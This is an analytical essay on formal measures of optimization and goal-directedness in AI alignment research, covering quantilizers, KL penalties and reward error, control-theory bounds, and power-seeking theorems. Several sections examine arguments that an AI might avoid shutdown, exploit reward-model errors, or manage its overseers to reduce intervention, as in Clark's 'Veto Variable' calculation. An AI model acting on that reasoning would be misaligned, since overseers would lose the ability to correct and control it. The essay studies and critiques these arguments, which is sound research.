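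People had confused how good a result is with how hard it is to achieve, and this exchange separates the two. Armstrong complained in 2012 that the 2008 measure records how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. The first six properties lead to a formula that records only how good the result is.

Two earlier attempts to include utilities had also failed. Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) tentatively suggested dividing expected utility's rate of increase by its current size. If expected utility rises from 1 to 2, a simple version of this formula gives a score of 1. Adding 100 to every utility changes no decision, but the same improvement then runs from 101 to 102 and scores about 0.01.

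MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had tried measuring every utility relative to the worst outcome's and asking what fraction of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the middle outcome scores 0 bits, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to the total. An impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score, but adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises the middle outcome's score to 0.58 bits. The formula implies that an outcome like this pushes scores towards those of the 2008 measure, although MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that it could push them as low as you like.

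### Garrabrant's repair

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His proposal starts with a measure of disturbance that ignores goals, such as KL divergence. It defines the amount of optimization as the smallest disturbance of the default that would have done at least as well as the action did. An action that changes the world a great deal therefore counts as little optimization if a much smaller change would have been just as good.

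An action that always produces the middle outcome is a drastic change, since it rules out the other two outcomes completely. But its expected utility is only 3, and a much smaller change also reaches 3: shifting the probabilities of the worst, middle and best outcomes from a third each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The action's score is the size of that smaller disturbance, 0.14 bits. An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, whose size is the smallest disturbance needed to get back to the default level. The even gamble scores about −0.02 bits, so the certain middle outcome now scores higher than the gamble, as it should.

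A simpler example shows a drawback of this repair. A mouse is at a junction where one path leads to cheese and the other to nothing. A mouse that chooses at random finds the cheese 50% of the time, but this one finds it 80% of the time. Under the 2008 measure, finding the cheese scores 1 bit and missing it scores 0, so this mouse averages 0.8 bits. The random mouse averages 0.5 bits, even though it isn't optimizing.

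Garrabrant's measure gives the random mouse 0. For the 80% mouse, the smallest disturbance that does as well is to raise the chance of cheese to exactly 80%:

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.32 bits

A mouse that finds the cheese 99% of the time scores about 2.3 bits. A mouse that always finds it has an infinite score, because the denominator of the second fraction is zero. The same mouse scores only 1 bit on the 2008 measure.

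The infinity depends on the direction of the KL divergence. This version puts the default distribution first, so it averages using the default's probabilities. If the mouse's distribution came first, the 80% mouse would score 0.28 bits and the perfect mouse 1 bit. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel noted that other measures of disturbance were possible.

Losing convex-linearity is a more basic problem. Suppose the 80% mouse knows the way on 60% of its runs and guesses on the others. The 2008 measure can score the two kinds of run separately and average them, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With Garrabrant's measure, the runs where the mouse knows the way would score infinity, yet the mouse as a whole scores 0.32. The measure also cannot score a single run in which a mouse found the cheese. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compared this to having entropy without information.

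### Utility as description length

Wentworth had already found another way to convert utilities into bits. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), he imagined a code like the one for Shannon's four letters, except that it gives short descriptions to the states of the world you want. If you want a house, states with a finished house get short descriptions and states with piles of lumber get long ones, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

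You can turn any utility function into a code like this. Each state gets a weight of 2 to the power of its utility, and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. A state with probability q gets a description of −log₂ q bits. Utilities of 0, 3 and 4 give weights of 1, 8 and 16, which add up to 25, so the descriptions are 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits long. The sure middle outcome takes 1.64 bits to describe, while the even gamble between the other two takes 2.64 on average. The sure outcome's description is exactly 1 bit shorter, and its expected utility is exactly 1 higher.

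This always works, because the average description length is a constant minus the expected utility. But if you double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the descriptions become 8.33, 2.33 and 0.33 bits long, and the sure thing saves 2 bits instead of 1, even though the agent would still make all the same choices. These "bits" are really units of utility, so they change whenever the unit of utility changes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel worked this out in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, after at first being unsure exactly what Wentworth's equivalence meant.

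Wentworth knew that the scale was arbitrary. He mainly wanted to describe an agent that maximizes expected utility as one that makes the world look like a particular model, rather than to find a measure. He hoped this description would provide better foundations for the theory of agents.

One commenter thought the scale might mean something for real systems, which tend to favor better options without always choosing the best one. The strength of that tendency could set the unit. One of the two authors agreed this was possible and asked how anyone would find the right scale.

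### Removing the agent

Wentworth's formula doesn't need a default distribution, but the other measures do. Constructing one can require knowing what the measure was supposed to reveal.

A comment on *Optimisation Measures* quotes Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, discussing an example of Yudkowsky's. A friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can predict that you will get there, but not any of the turns along the way. To measure your friend's optimization, you have to compare the drive with a default in which the car turns at random at every junction and probably ends up somewhere else.

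As with Deep Blue, this default differs from what you actually expect, because constructing it means forgetting your friend's abilities while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspected that any algorithm for doing this would need an "agency detector" to find the friend first. If so, you can only use the formula to check on agents you have already found.

Altair replied that people do this all the time and get sensible results. If you climb a hill expecting a forest and see a grid of suburban houses, you know immediately that the houses didn't get there at random. You can judge how competent a friend is by imagining what a typical person would have done in the same situation.

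He also suggested a default that doesn't require removing an agent. It compares how far the system's actual path goes up the ordering with the average for every path the whole system could follow. That average includes the optimizer, but this has little effect if most paths don't go up very far. Altair called a version of this "counterfactual optimization" in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023). You still have to decide how much weight each path gets, which he thought was unavoidable because optimization only makes sense relative to some expectation. Demski agreed that people can often imagine an agent away, but doubted that there was a satisfying mathematical way to do this without already being able to detect agents.

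Garrett Baker, a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, had a different objection. If you know exactly how a program works, its success doesn't surprise you. He thought it would be odd if an optimization algorithm stopped being one just because you wrote it and know where it will end up. Altair answered that the score measures how surprised you would be if you believed there was no optimizer, even if you don't actually believe that.

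This answer still depends a lot on the observer. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair imagined sending simple probes to a cloudy planet. They land all over the surface, then roll into a few small areas, which turn out to be the bottoms of craters. That would be very surprising if you knew only that the planet was round, but not if you had a map. Altair concluded that there isn't always an objective way to measure optimization, since the result depends on what you want to measure it against.

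MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's side gave a better reply, using the example of a robot that tidies a room. Suppose the room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot. If the room ends up tidy with the robot's help, the robot scores 11 bits. Learning more doesn't necessarily lower this score, which goes up if you become more certain that the room would have stayed untidy. If you don't like talking about imaginary worlds, you can make the same mess twice, put the robot in the room only once, and record what happens each time.

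An experiment answers the objection about the observer's knowledge for the robot or the mouse, although estimating a 1 in 2,048 chance would take many thousands of messy rooms. It doesn't answer Demski, because the experimenter has to know to leave out the robot.

### The bottle cap

Even if everyone agrees on the default, a high score may not mean there is an optimizer. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan criticized a family of definitions that includes Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes for something if there would be much less of it without the system, or with the system acting randomly. Filan pointed out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle. If the water in an open bottle has a 1 in 2,048 chance of still being there after a year, the cap scores 11 bits, as many as the robot. But the cap is just a rigid object that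 someone designed to keep the water in.

Filan, who credited Demski with the example, didn't find it completely convincing. Yudkowsky could reply that it is simpler to describe the cap as a rigid object than as an optimizer. So Filan also considered his liver, which is too complicated for that reply to work. Without a liver he would earn no money, but it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

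Filan later found examples of the opposite mistake. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go fairly well while Shin Jinseo, one of the world's best players, stands behind him, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. If Filan wins 70% of the time and Shin would win 95%, removing Filan makes his side more likely to win, so these definitions seem to imply that he is optimizing to lose. With Shin's 95% as the default, the 2008 measure gives Filan just 0.07 bits for a win.

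In *The ground of optimization*, Flint claimed to resolve the bottle cap and liver examples. He defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards its targets from a larger set of configurations, which he calls the basin of attraction, and recovers if something disturbs it.

The bottle cap doesn't count as an optimizer because the basin and the targets are the same. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to come back. Flint thought the question of whether the liver is doing the optimizing had no answer. A person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it. But asking whether the liver is doing the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

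The definition also allows for degrees of optimization. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. It also makes the system more fragile in one respect, because a small change to the robot's memory could break the robot or give it a different goal.

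Flint's solution fits an earlier suggestion by one of Filan's commenters, who imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap does equally well in normal circumstances, but the superintelligent one stays on in a much wider range of circumstances, including when people try to remove it.

Filan thinks that Flint's definition also handles the Go example, but Dovetail's *Defining optimization* still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case. The two groups may be defending different definitions. Dovetail defines an optimizing system as one whose path goes up a given ordering of states, and the definition doesn't mention recovering from disturbances. That makes it harder to explain why putting a cap on a bottle, which sharply limits where the water can go, doesn't count as optimization.

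Flint's definition gives the right answer about the cap, but Filan also wanted to be able to find an optimizer by examining a program's code, without running it in case it was dangerous. He worried that people training AI systems might produce an optimizer without realizing it. Flint's definition is about how a system behaves when you disturb it, so it doesn't explain what to look for in the code.

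A reviewer of Flint's post also objected that his definition is close to the standard idea of an attractor in dynamical systems theory, as Flint acknowledged, and that it leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different kinds of world without knowing in advance which one it is in. Ignoring this puts the danger from AI in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, even though AI needs very different solutions.

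### When an ordering is enough

Altair accepts that very simple things can count as optimizers under his framework. When someone suggested that a solar flare would, he agreed that it probably would. He said that the really dangerous AI systems will be agents, and that he wanted to understand optimization in general before studying agents.

He thinks optimization needs only an ordering of states, while agents need utilities because they have to choose between actions with uncertain results. Natural selection and gradient descent don't make such choices. Natural selection produces random mutations, and some of the organisms die. Gradient descent adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its error.

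Altair's 2012 formula used expected utility, but his 2023 draft uses only an ordering of states and a probability distribution over them. Suppose you toss three coins and want as many heads as possible. Three heads scores 3 bits, because it is one of eight equally likely results. Two heads scores 1 bit, because half of those results have at least two heads. Altair calls the difference between two states' scores relative optimization, so going from two heads to three is 2 bits, and you can calculate this without deciding how much better three heads is than two.

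Dovetail has made this approach into a research program. In *Order-theoretic optimization*, the group treats both states and time as orderings and hopes to prove theorems that apply very broadly. It wants general theorems partly for deconfusion, since they are often simpler and easier to understand, and partly because a theorem with fewer assumptions is more likely to apply to the real world. Dovetail doesn't expect engineers or regulators to learn any order theory. It also concedes that an ordering is enough to determine whether a system is going up, but not which of two systems is optimizing more strongly, which typically requires probabilities or utilities as well.

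*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a post from the research program AI Safety Camp, examines this difficulty. If two agents' results depend on chance, comparing the agents is like choosing between the gambles on states A to E, and the ordering alone isn't enough to decide. You could use a default distribution to give each state a score in bits, then compare the averages. But then the best optimizer is whichever agent maximizes an expected value, so you are again using something like a utility function. Since nearly every interesting environment involves chance, the post's author doubted that the ordering-only definition was very useful.

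Altair's distinction survives this objection only for systems that follow a single definite path, which are the ones he studies. Once chance is involved, anyone who compares averages has to decide how much better one state is than another. If they average bits, the default distribution determines those differences, as it did when 0, 3 and 4 became 0, 0.58 and 1.58.

### Does a negative result count as deconfusion?

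One part of this history matches the pattern in the first test but does poorly on the counterfactual check. In 2012 Altair proposed a formula whose results depended on the arbitrary zero of the utility function. By 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had listed invariance as a requirement, which rules out that formula, and Altair had stopped using utilities. But decision theorists already knew that a utility function has no natural zero, so people could have noticed the mistake without a measure of optimization.

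The impossibility result is a better example of clearing up a confusion. It shows that if a formula scores individual outcomes, averages correctly over chance, and always agrees with expected utility about which action is better, then it is just expected utility with a different zero and unit. Before the proof, it was reasonable to hope that such a formula could be something new. Someone might have suspected otherwise without the mathematics, but it took a proof to rule it out.

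A result like this should count even though it is negative. When Soares learned to think clearly about infinity, he learned, among other things, that you can't subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. Learning that a measure can't have all the properties you want is similar progress, although far fewer people had this confusion.

The result doesn't show what to look for instead. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suggested that utility functions might already be the right concept, or that the right concept might have nothing to do with utilities. They also worried that the analogy with information theory had put "form over substance", and that a search like theirs might need clear practical uses to guide it. They had no plans to continue, but they recommended that anyone who wanted to should study sequences of optimization steps. The information in two independent events is the sum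 of the information in each, but they hadn't found an equivalent rule for optimization.

Some of the clearest progress came from Flint's definition of optimization, which doesn't involve a number. Shah, who hadn't helped to develop it, used it in a comment on *The ground of optimization* to restate a basic argument about AI risk. As AI systems get better at reaching their targets despite disturbances, the disturbances they can overcome may include people trying to turn them off. Shah liked that the argument no longer assumed an AI that maximizes expected utility. But he couldn't use the definition to say what it means for an AI to be trying to do what its user wants.

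Filan's bottle cap example also featured prominently in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about trained systems that are themselves optimizers, and helped motivate the paper's focus on what happens inside a system instead of only on its behavior. Filan needed no formula for the example, although he was arguing against definitions like Yudkowsky's. The 2008 measure deserves some credit for giving him, Flint and Altair something exact to disagree with. The formulas themselves corrected mistakes about how to define optimization, but not about how any particular AI system would behave.

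## Do proved results depend on a measure?

The second test requires a theorem about something other than the measure itself. That rules out the 2023 impossibility result and a theorem about how MEG scores intermediate goals. The results that might pass are about harm, real value, information or shutdown. The counterfactual check for each is to remove the measure from the proof and see how much of the proof still works.

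### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, wanted an alternative to AI systems that always take the action with the highest expected utility. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her result, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a trusted default distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q.

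Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the default's. The proof takes only a few lines. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the default and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Choosing from the best tenth makes each action in that tenth ten times as likely as before and rules out the others. In general, no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, so if harm is never negative,

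expected harm = Σ Q(a) × harm(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] × harm(a) = (1/q) × the default's expected harm

Suppose q is 1/1000, and a human takes an action one time in a million, causing $1 million of damage that the utility function ignores. The human's expected damage is $1. If the action is in the best thousandth, the quantilizer takes it one time in a thousand, so its expected damage is $1,000, which is the theorem's upper bound.

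Choosing from the best thousandth also means scoring at least log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, on the 2008 measure. The proof doesn't use this score, so it doesn't show that limiting a system to 10 bits of optimization limits the harm it can do. Suppose there are a million actions, all equally likely by default. A system that always takes the 1,000th-best action scores the same 10 bits, because a thousandth of the actions are at least that good. But it has raised the probability of that action from one in a million to one, so if that is the harmful action, expected harm goes up by a factor of a million. A system that picks at random from the worst thousandth scores almost nothing, and Taylor's bound still applies to it.

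KL divergence doesn't give the bound either, because it averages the changes in probability and the proof depends on the largest one. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the default is also about 10 bits. A system that performs one disastrous action half the time and otherwise follows the default has a KL divergence of only about 9 bits, but it makes the disaster 500,000 times as likely.

The largest ratio of Q(a) to D(a) is itself a formal measure, and this one can't be removed, because all of the default's harm might come from the action whose probability rises most. If that action becomes t times as likely, expected harm also rises by a factor of t. Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most expected utility possible under a given limit on this ratio. If no action can become more than 1,000 times as likely, a quantilizer raises the best action to that limit, then the second best,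 and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

A measure of how far behaviour departs from a default passes this test. It has no preference ordering, though, and Yudkowsky's optimization power contributes nothing to the proved results.

The theorem also relies on the default being safe. If the humans whose behavior the default describes often do harm, a limit of 1,000 times their expected harm guarantees little. MIRI also mentions repeated games as a weakness. A system that quantilizes three decisions separately, with q at 1/1000 each time, can make a harmful sequence of actions a billion times as likely as it is under the default.

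Another condition is that the part of performance missing from the utility function can do unlimited harm but only limited good. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee disappears if the good is unlimited too. Suppose half of a human's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 1,000. These cancel out on average, so the human looks harmless, but a quantilizer choosing from the half that the utility function ranks highest might pick only the harmful actions. In that case, only copying the human (q = 1) has any guarantee.

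Carey also tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard tasks for learning programs. In each, a program trained to maximize the proxy got a high proxy score but did badly on the real objective. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers on all three tasks, but they clearly beat simple imitation only on the hopping-robot task, with q at 0.01. On a pinball game, the only task where the theorem gave any guarantee, they did slightly worse than imitation. The theorem didn't strictly apply, because the quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human play and only approximated the distribution they were supposed to choose from.

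### Small KL divergence, enormous error

Developers who train language models with a KL penalty hope that a model close to its starting point won't exploit mistakes in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of real value and an error, and finds that whether this hope is justified depends on how often the error is extremely large.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. For example, if that probability is 1/t³ for any t above 1, an error over 1,000 has a probability of one in a billion. If the model is then changed to produce such errors 1% of the time, with probabilities otherwise kept in proportion, these errors average 1,500 and the expected proxy score rises by about 15. The KL divergence from the original model is only 0.22 bits.

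An even smaller change can produce the same gain. Errors over a million have a probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ by default. Raising this to 1 in 100,000 also adds about 15 to the expected score, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0004 bits. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for every heavy-tailed distribution, some change of behaviour makes the expected proxy score as high as you like while keeping the KL divergence as small as you like. If real value is light-tailed, such a small change can hardly affect its average, so the model gets an excellent score while being hardly more useful than before.

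If the error is light-tailed, a policy can't raise the expected score by a fixed amount with arbitrarily little KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/2ᵗ. Making errors over 1,000 happen 1% of the time adds about 10 to the expected score and requires about 10 bits of KL divergence. Making errors over a million happen once in 100,000 times adds about as much and requires about as many bits. Kwa and colleagues proved that if real value and error are both light-tailed and independent, and real value has no upper limit, then expected real value grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty.

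You can't take KL divergence out of the first theorem, because it is about what a KL penalty can guarantee. The theorem still passes the test, because its conclusion is about real value and developers were already using the penalty. The result is negative but useful to anyone who planned to rely on a small KL divergence as evidence of safety.

Kwa and colleagues showed that the difference between heavy and light tails also appears without KL divergence, when you keep only answers whose proxy score passes a threshold. Suppose an answer's real value is equally likely to be 10 (good) or 0 (bad), and the error has the heavy tail from the example. If the threshold is 1,000, a good answer passes if its error is at least 990, and a bad one passes if its error is at least 1,000. These are almost equally likely, so the average real value rises only from 5 to about 5.08. With the light-tailed error,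 each extra point of error is half as likely as the one before, so a good answer is 1,024 times as likely to pass as a bad one, and the average real value rises to 9.99.

Keeping only the answers above a threshold is the same as quantilizing, and the 2008 measure is easy to interpret here. In the heavy-tailed case, about one answer in a billion passes the threshold of 1,000, which is 30 bits of optimization. With the light-tailed error, a threshold of 39 is equally strict, and the average real value is still 9.99. Thirty bits of optimization for the proxy therefore produce nearly the largest possible real gain when the error is light-tailed, but almost none when it is heavy-tailed.

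A limit on the largest change in probability would rule out making rare errors ten million times as likely, as in the first example. Taylor's bound would still hold and keep harm under control, but a quantilizer that selects heavily on a proxy like this one wouldn't achieve much.

The theorem proves that the KL penalty alone won't rule out such a policy, not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have increased KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. But light tails guarantee a good result only if error is independent of real value, and they thought this was probably false in practice. Measured overoptimization, where further training on a proxy makes real performance worse,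 also suggests that it is false.

### How much a controller has to observe

Soares wanted an upper bound on the optimization inside an optimizer. The closest older result comes from control engineering and relates what a controller can do to what it can observe.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, which appeared in 2000, compared two kinds of controller. One is blind, like a hand brake, and acts without observing the system's state. The other observes the state first, like a thermostat. They measured a controller's success by how much it reduces the system's entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty, and proved that

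entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + mutual information

The mutual information is the number of bits the controller's action shares with the system's initial state. It is zero for a blind controller.

Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or switch it. If both states are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. A blind controller can't reduce it, because switching a random bit gives another random bit. A controller that sees the bit can switch it only when it is 1, so the result is always 0, and observing 1 bit has let the controller remove 1 bit of entropy.

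The proof uses a point from Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. When a sighted controller takes a particular action, it does just what a blind controller that always took that action would do, except that the system starts from a different distribution, that of the initial states in which the sighted controller chooses that action. So for each action, the entropy falls by at most the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve. The sighted controller's observation accounts for the rest, since learning which action it chose reduces uncertainty about the initial state by exactly the mutual information. The bound is the sum of these two reductions. The actual reduction can't be larger, because someone who doesn't know which action the controller took is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does.

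The theorem gives a minimum requirement, the kind of result Shannon's entropy made possible for messages. If a chaotic system doubles the uncertainty about its position at every step, a controller needs at least one bit of observation per step to stop the uncertainty growing. An engineer can use that figure to decide how precise a sensor has to be. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a more general class of cost functions, and it also applies information theory to reducing drag in turbulent flow.

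Expected utility can't simply replace entropy in this theorem. A controller's expected utility gain is an average over pairs of a starting state and an action, so it can't exceed the gain from the best single pair. A blind controller also achieves that gain if it starts in that pair's state and always takes that pair's action. The best result for a blind controller therefore equals the best result for any controller, and we can no longer learn anything about information from the theorem.

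The result therefore depends on the measure, but entropy is the wrong measure for many purposes because, like KL divergence, it does not reflect whether an outcome is good or bad. Touchette and Lloyd considered reducing entropy necessary for control but accepted that it is not sufficient.

### The lock and the single bit

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. The control theorem seems to imply that the answer is one, but in the example of a simple lock, the number is much larger.

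Suppose a machine has a one-bit password and a 20-bit display. You enter a guess at the password along with any 20-bit message. If the guess is right, the machine displays your message. Otherwise the display stays the same. The password and the display both start random, and you want one particular message to appear.

If you see the password, you always succeed, and your message scores 20 bits on the 2008 measure because its default probability was about one in a million. If you have to guess, you succeed about half the time, scoring 20 bits when you succeed and 0 when you fail, for an average of about 10 bits. Seeing one bit therefore gains you about 10 bits of optimization. With a display of 2,000 bits it would gain you about 1,000, and the gain grows without limit as the display gets longer.

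The 2008 measure and entropy are different quantities, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because the entropy figures are just as surprising. The password and display start with 21 bits of entropy between them. If you see the password, you can fix the display and leave only the password's 1 bit of uncertainty, a reduction of 20 bits. If you guess, the display is fixed half the time and random the other half, so the average reduction is 10 bits, again 10 fewer than with one bit of observation.

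Touchette and Lloyd's theorem still holds because its proof takes the best blind reduction to be the largest that a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution, including one where the password is always 0. In that case a blind controller can enter 0 every time and remove all 20 bits. So the bound is 20 + 1 = 21 bits, and the reduction of 20 bits is within it.

Both claims are therefore correct, but they compare the sighted controller with different baselines. One bit of information can add any amount of optimization over what the controller would achieve without it in the same situation, but at most one bit over the best a blind controller could do in any situation. That best case can be a lucky situation in which the blind controller already has what the password would have told it.

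The lock also makes the theorem much less useful for finding out how much information a system has. A controller must observe the password to remove 20 bits of entropy from this machine every time. But the best blind reduction is also 20 bits, so subtracting it leaves only the true but uninformative bound that the controller observed at least zero bits. The machine's designer also supplied most of the power that the 2008 measure credits to whoever opens the lock.

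### Power as a measure

Turner's work on impact measures led him to a formal measure of power, which is the value an agent could get from a state, averaged over many possible goals. In 2021, he, Shah and three colleagues used this measure to prove that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions, which is probably the best-known theorem in this part of alignment research. Many environments where someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

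For example, suppose a robot can either accept shutdown or stay on and go to one of three rooms. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. The reward for shutdown averages 0.5. Staying on lets the robot choose the best of the three rooms, whose reward averages 0.75, so staying on gives it more power.

Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to shutdown in 6 of them and to one of the rooms in the other 18, so staying on is optimal for three quarters of these reward functions. The symmetry is that each assignment that makes shutdown best becomes three that make staying on best when shutdown's reward is swapped with each room's in turn.

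The count of 18 out of 24 doesn't use the figures for power. You need the measure to describe what the robot gains by staying on, or to compare more complicated states, but the conclusion about shutdown follows from the swaps alone. According to *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), Turner and Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a broad class of decision-makers that someone can retarget by changing a parameter, whether or not they are optimal. A robot that always goes to the outcome with the lowest reward also avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases, so a robot doesn't have to be good at getting reward to have this tendency.

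Power therefore partly passes this test. It gave researchers an exact statement to prove about something people cared about, but much of the proof works without the measure. Power also differs from optimization power because it measures what an agent could achieve from a state, not what the agent has done.

Turner came to doubt how people applied the theorem to trained systems. He argued that a trained policy doesn't optimize reward. It may pursue something else, or nothing in particular. Counting reward functions doesn't show which goals training produces. If developers train the robot until it reliably accepts shutdown, the fact that 18 of the 24 possible reward functions favour staying on is little reason to expect it to resist.

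Krakovna and Kramar answered part of this in 2023 by considering the goals an agent might learn instead of all possible reward functions. They assumed that the agent has some goal consistent with its behaviour in training, and argued that it would then probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark says this moves the idealized assumption without removing it, which seems right, because the argument still assumes that the agent learns a goal and reasons about how to achieve it.

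The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raised a different objection, about how strong these tendencies are. He argued that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards some choices, and that the biases depend on how the desires are randomly chosen. He found biases towards keeping one's desires and keeping options open, but he wouldn't give better than even odds that such an agent acts to promote its own survival. In the robot example, the 75% figure comes from having three rooms. If a robot that stayed on could reach only one room, the figure would be 50%, with no bias towards staying on. To apply the theorem to a real system, someone has to decide what the outcomes are and how many of them shutdown rules out.

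### Regret

Some newer theorems start from regret, the gap between what an agent achieves and the best possible result. For example, Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2025 that if an agent comes close enough to the best possible success rate on a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, an observer can work out an approximate model of its environment from its choices. The agent must therefore in some sense contain that model.

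The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose pulling a lever turns on a light 70% of the time, but you don't know this. You ask the agent to choose a goal for the next 100 pulls, either that the light comes on at most k times or that it comes on more than k times. An agent with no regret picks the more likely one. It chooses "more than k" for k up to 69 and "at most k" from 70 upwards. You can learn that the light comes on about 70% of the time by finding where the agent switches, even if you never pull the lever.

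The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its chance of success can be up to 30% lower, in relative terms, than the best available. It can then choose the wrong bet only when the two bets have fairly similar chances of success, which here means when k is 69 or 70. You would still place the light's probability between about 69% and 71%. Longer goals give more precise answers. With a single pull, the agent's choice only shows whether the light is more likely to come on than not.

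This theorem needs regret to express the assumption that the agent is competent. Its conclusion is about what the agent knows, which matters to anyone trying to understand a system they can't see inside, so it clearly passes the second test. It also avoids the problem that the lock poses for Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which also infers information from performance but compares the controller with a blind one given the best possible starting situation.

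Yudkowsky wanted a measure of optimization power so that he could say a system is powerful without describing how it works. A regret bound does that, and it doesn't require imagining the world without the agent, so Demski's problem of removing the optimizer doesn't arise.

But regret can't completely replace the 2008 measure. If both paths lead to cheese, a mouse has no regret whichever it takes, but it has done no optimization because it couldn't have failed. The 2008 measure would give this mouse 0 bits, since it compares the result with the default rather than with the best possible result. Low regret on one easy task isn't evidence of ability, which is why the theorem requires many different goals.

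Regret also requires you to know the goal and the best achievable result. That requirement is reasonable for an agent that accepts instructions, like the one choosing bets about the lever. But Yudkowsky also hoped to recognize an optimizer from an outcome that would be very unlikely without one. Someone who finds the display showing a meaningful message can roughly make that inference without knowing how well the best possible agent would have done. To calculate regret, they would first have to decide what the agent was trying to do and what else it could have done.

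None of these theorems starts from an ordering alone, the approach Dovetail proposes in *Order-theoretic optimization*. Taylor, Kwa and colleagues, and Touchette and Lloyd all used probabilities, and Turner and Richens also needed a best achievable result.

### The Veto Variable

A measure can also appear in an argument that would be just as strong without it. Clark argued in August 2026 that almost any settled goal gives an AI a reason to make humans less likely to override it. Even an AI that wants people to flourish might have a reason to manage its overseers, because they are a small part of the population whose welfare it values.

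In the central calculation, suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody intervenes. There is a 10% chance that someone will, and an intervention would reduce what it achieves by 60 units on average, so it can expect to achieve 94. If it could halve the chance of intervention without otherwise reducing what it achieves, it could expect 97. The same reasoning works for any goal that takes time and that an intervention would set back.

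Clark defines a goal-directed system as one whose behaviour is close to the behaviour that would maximize some objective. He cites a formal measure of goal-directedness, whose description fits MEG, as evidence that researchers can define and quantify this property. The measure is relative to a candidate goal, so a high score means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour well, but it may not be the system's real goal. Clark points this out and writes that his argument "does not need the stronger reading", because the calculation comes out the same way for any goal that meets his conditions.

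Some philosophers think that attributing a goal to a system is only a way of interpreting it. Clark cites the measure in reply, arguing that it makes the interpretation explicit. But the calculation doesn't use any score, so if you deleted the citation and kept the informal definition, the expected 94 units would still become 97.

Clark's argument depends on other assumptions. The AI must have preferences that a utility function can represent, and Clark accepts that his argument doesn't cover an AI with deliberately incomplete preferences, which one proposal for safe shutdown would create. The AI must also believe that interventions never correct its mistakes. Suppose each intervention still loses the AI 60 units of utility but also prevents errors that would have lost it 80. A 10% chance of intervention then raises the AI's expected utility by 2 units, and halving that chance would reduce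 the gain to 1. Such an AI could score very high on goal-directedness and still want its overseers to keep watching.

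## Can goal-directedness be computed for real systems?

Clark could cite a measure of goal-directedness without using any numbers from it. The third test, however, requires numbers from real systems. Goal-directedness looks like a good candidate because researchers can study it by watching what a system does and don't have to imagine the world without that system.

### Agents and devices

Much of this work starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to treat something as having beliefs and goals when this helps you predict what it will do. You can predict the path of a falling stone from Newton's laws, and assuming it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The workings of a program that plays Go well are a huge list of numbers, but you can predict a lot about what it will do just by assuming it wants to win.

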